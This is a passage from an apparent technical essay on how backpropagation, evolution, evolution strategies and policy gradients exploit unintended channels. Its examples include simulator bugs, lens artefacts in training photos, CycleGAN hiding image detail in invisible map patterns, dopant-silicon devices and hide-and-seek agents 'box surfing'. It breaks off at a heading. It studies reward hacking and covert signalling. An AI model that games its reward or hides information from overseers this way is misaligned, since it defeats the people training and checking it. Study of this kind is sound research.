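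Backpropagation differentiates each throw separately. A tiny change in strength doesn't change whether a given ball clears the wall, so every throw has a derivative of 0, and the average is 0 however many throws the program simulates. Because the derivatives are all the same, their spread is also 0 and doesn't reveal that the answer is wrong.

The sampling estimate multiplies each throw's score by its error w and averages the products. If four errors are −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1, only the last two throws score, and the estimate is (0.4 + 1.1)/4 = 0.375. An estimate from four throws will rarely be this close to the true value, since its standard error is about 0.3, but it is right on average. Policy gradients use the same idea.

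In this case the wall is in the code, where the programmer can see it. The program handles the wall with a conditional, and backpropagation differentiates only the branch the program took. It includes no term for the switch between branches, so an effect can be part of s and still contribute nothing to the computed gradient.

Many simulators soften such jumps into steep ramps, which fixes the problem in theory. If a ramp climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, about 0.4% of throws land on it, each with a derivative of 100, and the average is 0.4, as it should be. But in a batch of 100 throws, there is about a two-in-three chance that none lands on the ramp, which gives an estimate of 0 with no spread. If one throw lands there, the estimate is 1, more than twice the true slope. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It affects simulated friction in particular, because a narrower ramp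 makes the friction more realistic but the gradient estimates worse.

The errors affect where the search ends up as well as how fast it gets there. In one of Suh's tasks, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The best strikes were close to the point where the ball misses the bar. The search using the computed gradient went past that point and never recovered, while the search using the sampled estimate settled at a safe distance from it. In a tennis-like task with 21 control parameters, the controller trained on computed gradients still missed many of the balls.

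How much this matters for ordinary robotics is open to dispute. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran the experiments and again found that computed gradients failed near collisions and friction thresholds. But in a task where one block pushes another through stiff contact, they found that the problem was noise, not the bias they had expected. They also tested three standard benchmarks, a pole on a cart, a hopping robot and a four-legged robot, making contacts 50 times stiffer than usual for the hopping robot and 10 times stiffer for the four-legged one. A method that mixed computed and sampled gradients, giving more weight at each time step to whichever varied less, did well without any test for discontinuities.

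Onoda and colleagues conclude that noise is the main obstacle on these benchmarks. This is reassuring for people who train walking robots, but it is weaker evidence about exploits, because a jump that hardly affects normal walking could still separate normal behaviour from a bug that greatly raises the score. On the hopping robot, backpropagation alone also did worse than the sampled estimate alone.

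### Lens errors in the training data

Backpropagation readily finds channels that enter through the training data. In an early case, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, 2015) wanted a network to learn about objects without labelled photographs. They cut pairs of small patches from each picture and trained the network to tell which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They argued that doing this well would require recognising objects and their parts.

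They expected shortcuts and blocked the ones they could think of. A line or texture running from one patch into the next could reveal their relative position, so they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels.

The researchers had not considered the effect of the lens. Lenses focus different colours slightly differently, an effect called chromatic aberration, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture slightly towards the centre. The separation between green and magenta in a patch therefore depends on where the patch lay in the photograph. A network that detects this separation can work out where both patches lay and compare their positions without recognising anything in the picture.

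Doersch and colleagues saw the first sign when they looked at which patches the network treated as similar. Some matching patches had nothing in common except their position in their photographs. To test whether a network could detect that position, they trained one to predict a patch's coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the green–magenta component from every pixel, a change almost invisible to the eye, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321.

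Choosing the best tenth of images makes any predictor look better, so the fairer comparison is between 0.255 and 0.321. The increase after such a slight change to the colours is good evidence that the network had been using the colours. For the main task, the team either applied the same colour correction or replaced two of the three colour channels in each patch with noise.

*Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) reports the same cue in a different self-supervised task, where the network could use lens errors to tell whether an input was a tile cut from an image or a shrunken copy of the whole. Making two thirds of the training images grey improved the results but did not completely solve the problem, and removing colour altogether made the network less useful for other tasks.

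Chromatic aberration is a physical effect that nobody put in the model, much like the stray effects in Thompson's chip. Backpropagation could detect it because the camera had already recorded it as a pattern in the pixel values, so the loss had ordinary derivatives with respect to the weights that responded to it.

### A picture hidden inside a map

A channel can also lie among the network's own operations. CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, trains two networks together. Call them A, which turns aerial photographs into street maps, and B, which turns maps into aerial photographs. Other networks judge whether the outputs look realistic. A further part of the loss, called cycle consistency, compares each photograph x with the result of turning it into a map and back:

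‖B(A(x)) − x‖

A matching term applies to maps. The intention was to make A express the photograph's content in the map's visible features, but a street map leaves out roof colours and trees. Many photographs therefore correspond to the same map, and no network could recover the right one from the visible features alone.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a system trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The area was plain grey on the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph because the map carried the missing details in a faint, fine-grained pattern. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph tested, and in systems trained on other kinds of image.

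Boosting local contrast revealed texture in parts of the map that looked blank. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little harm, so the signal must be in the fine detail. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

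In the most direct test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a grass field in the photograph, at a different place in each of two copies, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, B generated both trees. Adding one of the changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the meaning of the pattern depended on the rest of the image.

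Backpropagation could build this code because the map was an intermediate result in one chain of differentiable operations. The program computed how the reconstruction error would change with each pixel of the map and used the result to adjust A. It adjusted B at the same time, and B became more sensitive to faint signals. As training went on, Chu and colleagues found that they could make B produce a photograph of their choice with smaller and smaller changes to a map.

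Chu and colleagues wrote that the model learns to "cheat", and the case fits the definition of reward hacking, with a loss in place of a reward. The designers had not accounted for the possibility that a map could carry information nobody can see. As one remedy, Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map a fourth image channel to hold the extra information, so that the networks would be less likely to hide it.

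### Shortcut learning in recent vision models

Researchers now call this reliance on an unintended cue in the data "shortcut learning", and recent work has found it with cues as faint as lens errors. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier could often tell from those numbers how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. The researchers also tried to identify the camera's manufacturer after covering 95% of each photograph to suppress information about its subject. Guessing would be right 11% of the time, but accuracy was above 20% with every network trained on images and captions, and above 30% with some.

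These results show that the information is present but not why training put it there. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reason is that image settings happen to correlate with image content. For example, people photograph football with longer lenses than they use for plots of land. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each class of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then recompressed every training image, varying the proportion that received the setting for their class from 0% to 100% and giving the rest a random setting.

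The stronger the link between class and compression, the more the trained network relied on compression. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only when the link was strong, while accuracy rose on test images recompressed with the same class-to-setting rule. With a perfect link, the network's internal representation almost completely mixed photographs of two different classes, and separated them more clearly by compression setting than by subject. These networks also learned more about resizing and camera make, although the experimenters had not tied either to the classes.

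Most of the links between JPEG settings and classes in this experiment were far stronger than natural ones. In ordinary ImageNet, the association is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A network trained on the original images revealed more about compression than one trained on images with random settings, which suggests that even this weak link has an effect. But random recompression also trains a network to ignore compression, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the link.

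A second experiment used levels of association closer to those found in practice. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images from a web collection, with associations between subject and camera settings of 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396. Camera traces interfered most with subject recognition in networks trained on the set with the strongest association.

The remedies have changed little since 2015. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and turning them grey during training greatly reduced the networks' sensitivity to camera and processing traces. It also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, as one would expect if the networks had been relying on the traces instead of shape.

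### Where the derivative stops

The same distinction applies to the exploits that evolved in simulators. If someone had trained Karl Sims's swimming creatures by backpropagation through his simulator, the integration error should have been available as a channel, because the error follows from the update formula and differentiating the formula also differentiates the error. In the spring example, the energy factor 1 + (ωΔt)² has the derivative 2ωΔt² with respect to ω. This is positive, so gradient training that rewards energy favours faster twitching.

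By contrast, the overflow in Robert Feldt's aircraft brake simulation produced its false zero only when a machine ran the formula. As written, the formula made stress rise with force, so its derivative would have pointed towards gentler braking, or would have vanished if the stored zero multiplied it later. Cheney's drifting robots fall between the two cases. Everything they exploited was in the code, but the exploit depended on a whole-number count of cells and a collision check, and backpropagation cannot differentiate a jump in either.

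Backpropagation has even less access to effects in the outside world. Onoda and colleagues point out that an unbiased simulator gradient is unbiased only for the score inside the simulator, and that errors in moving to a real robot are a separate problem. Engineers can include some physical effects in the calculation by running the forward pass on a real device, and reinforcement learning can respond to others through measured reward.

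In all these cases, backpropagation follows a channel that alters its training data or written operations, as long as the score changes smoothly along the way. It gets no derivative for a channel that acts only in the machine's execution of the program or in the world after the program has produced its output.

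## Physical devices trained by both methods

Engineers train hardware with gradients, even though backpropagation has no derivative for an effect that arises only in the hardware. To do so, they fit a model to measurements of the device, pair measured outputs with derivatives from a model, or measure the derivatives in the device itself. A group at the University of Twente has trained one family of silicon devices by evolution, by gradient descent on a fitted model, and by measured gradients. Its experiments are close to a controlled comparison of these methods, but they differ in more than the training method.

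The device is a patch of silicon implanted with boron atoms, with eight metal electrodes on top. Seven electrodes take voltages and the eighth delivers a current. Some of the voltages carry the input data, and the training method adjusts the others.

### Evolution on the device

The work grew out of an earlier experiment with metal nanoparticles. In *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic*, Bose and colleagues (2015) argued that conventional circuit design leaves out physical processes that could be useful. Their example was capacitive crosstalk, in which a changing voltage on one conductor disturbs another without touching it. Using a genetic algorithm to choose the control voltages, they could turn the same disordered network into any Boolean logic gate.

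Thompson's circuit surprised people by using effects outside the digital model, but here the designers intended to use unmodelled effects. They had little theory of how a given set of voltages would perform, so almost everything of interest in F = m + u was in u.

Chen, van Gelder and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon*, applied the same approach to boron in silicon. A logic gate needs two input voltages, which leaves five controls. XOR is the hard case because its output must be high only when exactly one input is on. The current has to rise when one input switches on and fall when the second does too, which is impossible in a device whose current only rises with voltage. They evolved settings for every Boolean gate, including XOR. They also evolved four-input filters for images of handwritten digits, which substantially improved on a linear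 classifier applied to the original images.

A later paper from the group, Kareem, Cassola and colleagues (2026), *Space‐Charge‐Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear‐Processing Units*, gives the fitness for a gate. The program fits a straight line to the measured current against the desired output of 0 or 1, and computes

fitness = d / (√r + 0.2 c)

where d is the gap between the low and high currents, r is the error left over from the fit and c is the current when the output should be 0.

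Success at gates is weak evidence of what evolution or gradients add, because random guessing can be enough to find them. Kareem and colleagues tried 10,000 random settings of the control voltages on a newer version of the device and found all the major gates among them.

### Gradient descent on a fitted model

Ruiz Euler and colleagues (2020), in *A deep-learning approach to realizing functionality in nanoelectronic devices*, searched for control voltages on a model of the device instead of on the device itself. They measured the device's current at many combinations of voltages and trained a neural network to predict it. This network is a surrogate model, a differentiable stand-in for the real system. They then held its weights fixed, backpropagated through it to find good control voltages, and applied those voltages to the silicon. The device performed the classification tasks as the surrogate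 had predicted.

Most of the measuring comes before training. A surrogate described in *Dopant Network Processing Units* (2020) used 4.5 million measured pairs of voltages and currents. With seven voltages, that is equivalent to a grid with about nine values per electrode, or one every 0.2 volts on the electrodes with the widest range. The surrogate has to interpolate between the measurements, so it could miss an effect confined to a narrow range of voltages. People can then use the surrogate for one task after another without measuring the device again until they transfer the result.

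The surrogate is also unreliable outside the range of its training data. *Critical nonlinear aspects of hopping transport for reconfigurable logic in disordered dopant networks* (2023) compared a physical simulation with a surrogate and stayed well inside the surrogate's training range to avoid extrapolating. Gradient descent needs a similar restriction, because otherwise it can settle on voltages where the surrogate wrongly predicts a good score.

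The performance lost in moving from model to device depends on how large the surrogate's errors are at the settings that training chose. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) checked this. During training, the researchers added random noise to the surrogate's output, scaled to the spread of its known errors. They then replaced a surrogate in one layer of a trained image network with a physical device. The device's output differed from the noiseless surrogate's by less than the added noise did. The network had therefore been trained with larger errors than it met on transfer, at least in the voltage range it used.

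Such good agreement isn't guaranteed for other hardware. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) reviews the many ways people train physical systems. Later work from Twente cites it for the point that model-based training can't always avoid a loss of accuracy on the device.

### Effects that the measurements vary

The dopant devices are an unusually clear example of a surrogate learning an effect its designers had not identified. For years the group believed that charge crossed the silicon by hopping between boron atoms, and Chen and colleagues attributed the device's nonlinearity to this hopping. Kareem and colleagues now argue that the main cause is space charge, the build-up of injected charge between the electrodes, which changes the electric field that drives the current.

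Kareem and colleagues had several reasons to doubt hopping. It could explain how the current varied with temperature only if the energy barrier was implausibly high, and newer devices worked at room temperature, where hopping should matter less. In test strips of different lengths, the voltage at which the current changed from one regime to another grew with the square of the length, as a space-charge account predicts, and simulations gave the same pattern. However, the simulations match the measured curves only if most of the implanted boron in the channel is electrically inactive, and the team had to assume that 5% was active. The evidence that hopping is not necessary is strong, but some details of the space-charge account depend on that assumption.

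The fitted surrogate network reproduced the space-charge effect, although no one had named it, because space charge depends on the voltages and the measurements varied them. An effect missing from the designer's mental model can therefore still be present in the model used for training. For the surrogate method, m is the fitted network and u is whatever that network gets wrong.

Suppose the current also depends on a condition other than the seven voltages, such as temperature. If the experimenters vary the temperature and record it as an extra input, the surrogate can learn its effect. If the temperature varies but nobody records it, the surrogate learns an average over temperatures, and the remaining variation looks like noise. If the temperature stays constant, the surrogate is accurate at that temperature but has no information about any other.

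Temperature has a large effect on these devices. At low voltage, their resistance follows

R = R₀ exp(E / kT)

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that Kareem and colleagues put at 0.3 to 0.4 electronvolts. With those values, warming a device from 300 to 310 kelvin cuts its resistance by roughly a third. The current also depends strongly on temperature at the higher voltages used for computing. Early devices sat in liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin, which kept this channel closed during training. A room-temperature device has no such protection.

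Another condition is the voltage on the silicon wafer underneath. The older devices conducted almost linearly at room temperature, but a positive voltage on the wafer made them nonlinear enough to use. A surrogate with one input for each of the seven electrodes has no input for the wafer, so it can't predict the effect of changing that voltage.

Drift is harder to judge. *Dopant Network Processing Units* describes a device's function as consistent over time once its control voltages are set. But the devices have 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, and Chen, Bobbert and van der Wiel (2021), in *1/f Noise and Machine Intelligence in a Nonlinear Dopant Atom Network*, note that these slow fluctuations limit how a system can operate. A device can keep computing the same logic gate while its current drifts, provided the gap between the high and low levels stays wide enough.

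### Measured errors with modelled derivatives

Keeping the device in the training loop reduces the dependence on a model. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) introduced physics-aware training in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm for arbitrary physical systems* and used it to train optical, mechanical and electrical systems. The forward pass runs on the device, and the backward pass runs through a differentiable model of it.

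Let h(θ) be the device's real output for parameters θ, g(θ) the model's output, and t the target. With the loss ½(h − t)², the update is

θ_new = θ − η · (h(θ) − t) · ∇g(θ)

where η sets the step size. The error h − t comes from a measurement, while the direction ∇g comes from the model. For a small step, the new error is approximately the old error multiplied by

1 − η (∇h · ∇g)

so the real loss falls as long as the dot product of the real and modelled gradients is positive. The model doesn't have to be right. It only has to point within 90 degrees of the true direction.

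In an example with two parameters, a and b both start at 0, the target is 1, and η = 0.05. The model is g = 3a + b. The device's output starts at 0, so the error is −1 and the update adds 0.15 to a and 0.05 to b.

Suppose the real device follows h = 3a − b, so the model has the wrong sign for b. The new output is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, and the error falls from 1 to 0.6. Because the model is right about a, which has the larger effect on the output, repeated updates bring the output to the target.

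Suppose the device follows h = a − 4b. The same update gives 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the error grows to 1.05. Each further update increases the error by another 5%, and a smaller step only slows this growth.

The first device also shows the benefit of measuring the error. Gradient descent on the model alone stops at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, where the model's output is 1. The device's output at those settings is only 0.8, but the 0.2 shortfall doesn't show up until someone transfers the settings to the device. Physics-aware training continues to a = 0.375 and b = 0.125, where the device's actual output is 1.

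A model can also leave out a parameter's effect. Suppose the model is g = 3a but the device follows h = 3a + 2b. The modelled derivative for b is zero, so the program never changes b. If b starts at 0 and the hardware limits a to 0.2, the output gets stuck at 0.6, even though raising b to 0.2 would bring it to the target of 1. A genetic algorithm that mutates b and measures the result could find that improvement. Physics-aware training can correct for an unmodelled effect on the output, but it can't learn to use that effect through a parameter whose modelled derivative is zero.

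### Derivatives measured in the silicon

Measuring the derivative removes this restriction. *Gradient Descent in Materio* (Boon, Ruiz Euler and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do this in the dopant devices, and *Gradient descent in materia through homodyne gradient extraction* (Boon, Cassola and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. The method adds a small sine wave to each control voltage, each at a different frequency, and measures how much of each wave appears in the output current.

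For one control voltage V, a wave of amplitude α changes the current by approximately

(∂I/∂V) · α sin(2πft)

The program multiplies the measured current by sin(2πft) and averages over time. Since the average of sin² is one half, the result is (∂I/∂V) · α/2, and dividing by α/2 gives the derivative. For example, with a wave of 8 millivolts and a slope of 5 nanoamps per volt, the current swings by 0.04 nanoamps either way. The average of the product is 0.02 nanoamps, and dividing by 0.004 volts gives 5 nanoamps per volt. Waves at other frequencies average to nearly zero, so the program can measure all seven electrodes at once.

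Boon and colleagues found that waves with frequencies 10 Hz apart interfered with one another, while a spacing of 40 Hz gave derivatives as accurate as those from measuring one electrode at a time. Measuring a full gradient took 0.1 seconds. The alternative, changing a voltage by a small step and measuring the change in current, operates at the low frequencies where 1/f noise is worst, and its estimates had about a hundred times the variance.

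The program then multiplies the measured derivative of the current by the derivative of the loss with respect to the current, which is known because people wrote the loss. For gates, the loss was

E = (1 − ρ) / σ(s)

where ρ is the correlation between the measured and desired currents, s is the separation between low and high currents, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The method found all 16 two-input truth tables in at most 300 updates each. If the program measures a gradient at all four input combinations for every update, that comes to about two minutes of gradient measurements.

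A harder task was to tell points inside a sphere from points in a shell around it. Three electrodes carried the coordinates, leaving four as controls. After training on 300 points, the device classified 94% of 1,000 test points correctly. Boon and colleagues chose the threshold between high and low currents to maximise accuracy, which slightly inflates the 94% if they chose it on the test points.

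They also report that a genetic algorithm could not solve the sphere task, and that the surrogate method took far longer for similar or worse accuracy. This is the most direct comparison of the procedures, and it suggests that access to physics does not decide the outcome by itself. The genetic algorithm and the measured gradients both used the real device, but only the gradients succeeded.

Still, a failed run is weak evidence that a method can't do something, and the gradient method's developers made the comparison. The older results don't settle the matter either, because the genetic algorithm that found gates used a different score from the gradient methods. Running a genetic algorithm on the surrogate as well would help separate the effect of the search rule from that of the hardware.

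### Fast and slow effects

A measured derivative includes effects nobody has modelled, but only those that respond to small waves at the chosen frequencies. Boon and colleagues point out that the waves must be slow enough for the device to follow. An effect that takes seconds to respond would hardly appear in a measurement lasting 0.1 seconds. Kareem and colleagues saw a feature in the noise at 0.08 Hz, about one cycle every twelve seconds, and tentatively attributed it to defects catching and releasing charge. A genetic algorithm could select for such a slow effect if each evaluation lasted long enough.

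The opposite error can also occur, when waves pass through a channel that doesn't affect the score. Stray capacitance carries current only while a voltage is changing, so it would add to the measured waves but make no difference when the finished device runs at steady voltages. Boon and colleagues put the output amplifier on the device's own circuit board to avoid capacitive crosstalk in the wiring, which would have corrupted the gradient. Inside a material, however, crosstalk was one of the effects that Bose and colleagues hoped evolution would exploit.

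Other groups are extending measured gradients to different hardware. *Multiplexed gradient descent* (2023) applies the same principle of separate perturbations to neural networks built in hardware, and notes that the gradient estimate becomes exact only with infinitely long measurements and vanishingly small perturbations. *Training nonlinear optical neural networks with Scattering Backpropagation* (2025) proposes sending light through an optical system, computing the error at the output, and feeding a small error signal back in. The resulting change in the outgoing light gives the gradient information.

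Some of these methods still need a model. *Optical Implementation of Equilibrium Propagation Using Spatial Photonic Ising Machines* (2026) starts from a formula for the energy of an optical system. Some of the derivatives are easy to measure with light, and the paper shows that the rest could in principle come from two extra measurements and a small digital correction. The formula determines how the measurements are interpreted, so a physical effect missing from it could show up in the readings and still push the parameters the wrong way.

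### Tests for unintended effects

The comparisons between methods on the dopant devices cover accuracy, training time and noise. Boon and colleagues do not describe testing whether settings found by one method depend more on unintended effects than settings found by another. Kareem and colleagues investigated how the devices conduct, but not how the choice of training method affects what a trained device relies on.

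Researchers could test this by training one device to the same score with each method, then changing the temperature or the wafer voltage and measuring how much performance each solution loses. They could also load the settings onto a second device, much as Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the chip. Kareem and colleagues expect a mechanism based on ordinary electrostatics to make training easier to transfer between devices. If evolved settings transferred worse than gradient-trained ones with equal scores, that would be direct evidence that evolution relies more on the peculiarities of one piece of silicon.

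## Reinforcement learning from measured reward

The experiments on dopant devices measured gradients directly, but only for effects that varied with small waves in the control voltages. Policy gradients need only a recorded reward, and they work even when the system doesn't respond smoothly. A reinforcement-learning run can therefore exploit physical effects and software bugs that backpropagation can't differentiate.

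### Why the environment drops out of the formula

For a single action, the policy gradient follows from the identity ∇p = p ∇ log p. Most tasks take many steps, and the environment responds to each action before the network chooses the next. Even then, the gradient doesn't require the derivative of the environment's response.

Let s be the state of the environment and a an action. The probability of a whole episode is

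P(episode) = q(s₀) · Π p(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where p is the network's probability of choosing an action, q is the environment's probability of producing a state, and Π multiplies over the steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the p terms depend on θ, so every q term has a derivative of zero, and

∇F(θ) = E[ R · Σ ∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

where R is the total reward recorded for the episode. The program needs no formula for q or R. It runs the episode, reads off R and multiplies.

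A simulator bug or stray coupling in a real robot changes q or R. Either effect enters the formula through the recorded reward, just as an intended effect does. If the actions that trigger a bug tend to come with higher reward, the update makes them more likely.

The program still differentiates the network as written, so a policy gradient has no derivative for rounding that changes the network's choices.

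### Noise in the parameters instead of the actions

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, derive the ES update from the same identity. In a policy gradient, the random draw is an action. In ES, it is the whole parameter vector, θ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise and σ sets its size. The log-probability of drawing a particular vector θ′ is, apart from a constant,

−|θ′ − θ|² / 2σ²

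and its derivative with respect to θ is (θ′ − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Putting this into the identity gives

∇E[ F(θ + σε) ] = E[ F(θ + σε) · ε ] / σ

The left-hand side is the slope of the average score over a cloud of nearby parameter settings. OpenAI's ES team describes this average as a blurred version of the score, which has a slope even where the score itself jumps. The method doesn't require derivatives inside the network, so rounding there affects this slope just as anything else that changes F does.

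OpenAI's version replaces the scores with their ranks before computing the update, so one very large score cannot dominate it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared it with canonical ES, a simpler procedure from the 1970s that does not estimate a gradient. Canonical ES scores several hundred noisy copies, keeps the best and moves θ to their weighted average. On eight Atari games it did about as well as OpenAI's version and sometimes better, and in Qbert it exploited a bug. The comparison shows that ES can work without resembling a policy gradient, but not which method is better, because results varied widely between runs and there were only three runs per setting.

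### A bug worth two points

Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and two actions, A and B. It picks B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise picks A. The designer believes that both actions earn 1, but a bug gives B a reward of 3. The designer's model m of the average reward is therefore 1 for every θ, with a slope of 0, while the real average reward is 1 + 2p. At θ = 0, p is ½ and has a slope of ¼, so the real average reward has a slope of ½.

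For the policy gradient, the derivative of the log-probability at θ = 0 is ½ for B and −½ for A. Multiplying by the rewards gives 1.5 when the program samples B and −0.5 when it samples A. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.5, which equals the gradient of the expected reward.

With σ = 0.1, ES can test one copy at θ = 0.1 (ε = 1) and another at θ = −0.1 (ε = −1). Their average rewards are about 2.05 and 1.95. Multiplying each reward by its ε, averaging the results and dividing by σ gives (2.05 − 1.95)/(2 × 0.1), which is again 0.5.

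Both methods find the bug's contribution, but ES needs more data. If each ES copy plays only once, it earns 1 or 3 almost at random, so the difference of 0.1 is hard to detect. With these numbers, ES needs about a hundred times as many plays as the policy gradient to get an equally precise estimate.

Longer episodes favour ES over the policy gradient. The policy gradient sums one random term per step, and OpenAI's team calculates that the variance of this sum grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps. ES draws its noise once per episode, so the variance of its corresponding term does not grow with episode length. The team assumes that the two methods explore about equally and that single actions correlate only weakly with the final reward.

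ES also works without random actions. Suppose the network always plays B when θ is above 0 and A otherwise, and training has reached θ = −0.1. Every episode earns 1, so a policy gradient has no variation in reward to learn from. With σ = 0.1, about one ES copy in six has θ above 0 and earns 3.

The two methods also differ in which channels they can follow. Suppose the recorded reward rises by 0.3θ whichever action the network takes, perhaps because larger weights make the processor draw more power and this disturbs the sensor that records the reward. The full slope of the average reward has two parts:

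∇F(θ) = E[ R ∇ log p ] + E[ ∇R ]

In the second part, ∇R is the change in reward when θ changes but the action stays the same. The standard policy gradient computes only the first part, so it still gives 0.5. ES measures the total, which is 0.8. A policy gradient can therefore reinforce any channel that runs through the sampled actions, while ES can also follow one that runs from the parameters to the score without passing through those actions.

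### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

ES estimates a gradient by design, but a search that only mutates and selects can also follow one. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* for a very simple kind of evolution with a single network. At each step, the program adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. The program keeps the change if the loss U does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old network. A larger β makes selection stricter.

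The argument is easiest to follow with one parameter. For a small mutation ε, the loss changes by about ε times its slope, U′. Half of all mutations go downhill, and the program accepts them all. It accepts an uphill mutation with probability of roughly 1 − βεU′, so slightly fewer uphill moves survive. Without selection the moves would cancel. The missing uphill moves leave an average step of

−(βσ²/2) · U′

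which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The random part of each step remains, with a standard deviation of about σ.

The random part can be large. With β = 1, σ = 0.01 and a slope of 2, the average step is −0.0001, a hundredth the size of the typical random step. At a constant slope, the drift would take about 10,000 mutations to match the random spread. The correspondence is clear only in an average over many runs, or over a long run with a steady slope.

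If the program accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the average step still points downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the loss is. Whitelam and colleagues tested this case by training networks to reproduce a sine curve. In a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs stayed close to the path of gradient descent. In a deep network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs did too.

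The proof assumes that the loss is a deterministic function of the parameters and is approximately linear over the width of a mutation. When Whitelam and colleagues used larger mutations, the average path departed from gradient descent, although the networks could still learn. With even larger mutations, learning stopped. A large mutation can carry a network across a ridge in the loss to a lower region that the local slope gives no information about.

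The proof doesn't cover recombination, because mixing two networks can produce a child far from both parents. Whitelam and colleagues explicitly exclude populations whose members exchange information, as well as mutations that change a network's wiring. The result also doesn't apply to Thompson's circuit, because the bits that configure it either flip or stay the same. Mutations therefore can't shrink towards zero, and the score has no slope with respect to a bit.

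A score with thresholds is a problem even when the parameters are continuous. On a flat stretch between two thresholds, the slope is zero, so the equation predicts random wandering. A mutation large enough to cross a threshold could still raise the score, but the small-mutation limit excludes such mutations.

The theorem describes a correspondence between two search rules applied to the same loss, U, which is whatever loss the program receives. It does not show that evolution and backpropagation can use the same channels. In the sine-curve experiments, U was an ordinary calculation that backpropagation could differentiate. If the loss came from a chip, small mutations would follow the slope of the chip's real behaviour, including the unmodelled part u, while backpropagation would follow the slope of the written model.

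### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

Policy-gradient training has found exploits in simulated physics, much as evolution did in the older anecdotes. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. At each step, hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. Players could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place, but no reward depended directly on handling objects.

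After about 25 million episodes, hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Ten million episodes later, hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end there.

At about 380 million episodes, seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let players push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so a player who stood on a box and held it could take the box along. The designers had written this rule but had not foreseen its consequence. Hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

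Backpropagation through the simulator would have given little useful gradient, because grabbing was an on-or-off action and the reward jumped between −1 and 1. The policy gradient needed only some episodes in which seekers on boxes saw more hiders. Surfing offered little extra reward until hiders locked the ramps far away, because before then seekers could carry a ramp to the shelter. The long delay before surfing appeared is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

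Other exploits depended more directly on errors in the physics. The trade site Packt Hub reports that hiders abused the contact rules to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers shot upwards by running a ramp at a wall at the right angle. In rare cases hiders ran away endlessly with a box, until the designers added a penalty for leaving the area. OpenAI writes in its account of the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

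### Effects that no action varies

A policy gradient cannot respond to every influence on the reward. The average of ∇ log p is always zero because probabilities must add up to 1. As *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes, the policy gradient is therefore the covariance between the reward and ∇ log p, which measures how much the two vary together. A bug that adds 5 points to every episode, whatever the network does, leaves this covariance unchanged, so training does not respond to it.

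The same holds for an effect that varies independently of the actions. If a warm laboratory raises the readings on some days, the warmth adds noise to the updates but does not push them in any consistent direction. But if some action can influence the temperature, say by running a motor harder, training can reinforce that action even if nobody has noticed the link.

Rewards that arrive too late also have little or no effect on training. An action may change what happens after the episode ends, but the formula multiplies its log-probability only by the reward counted within the episode. Many programs apply a discount, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

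*Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training gradients actively push a model to optimise, and warns that this may not be the episode one would naturally assume. For example, if a chatbot conversation lasts twenty replies but training rewards each reply separately, without counting anything that happens afterwards, the incentivized episode is one reply.

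### Selection around gradient training

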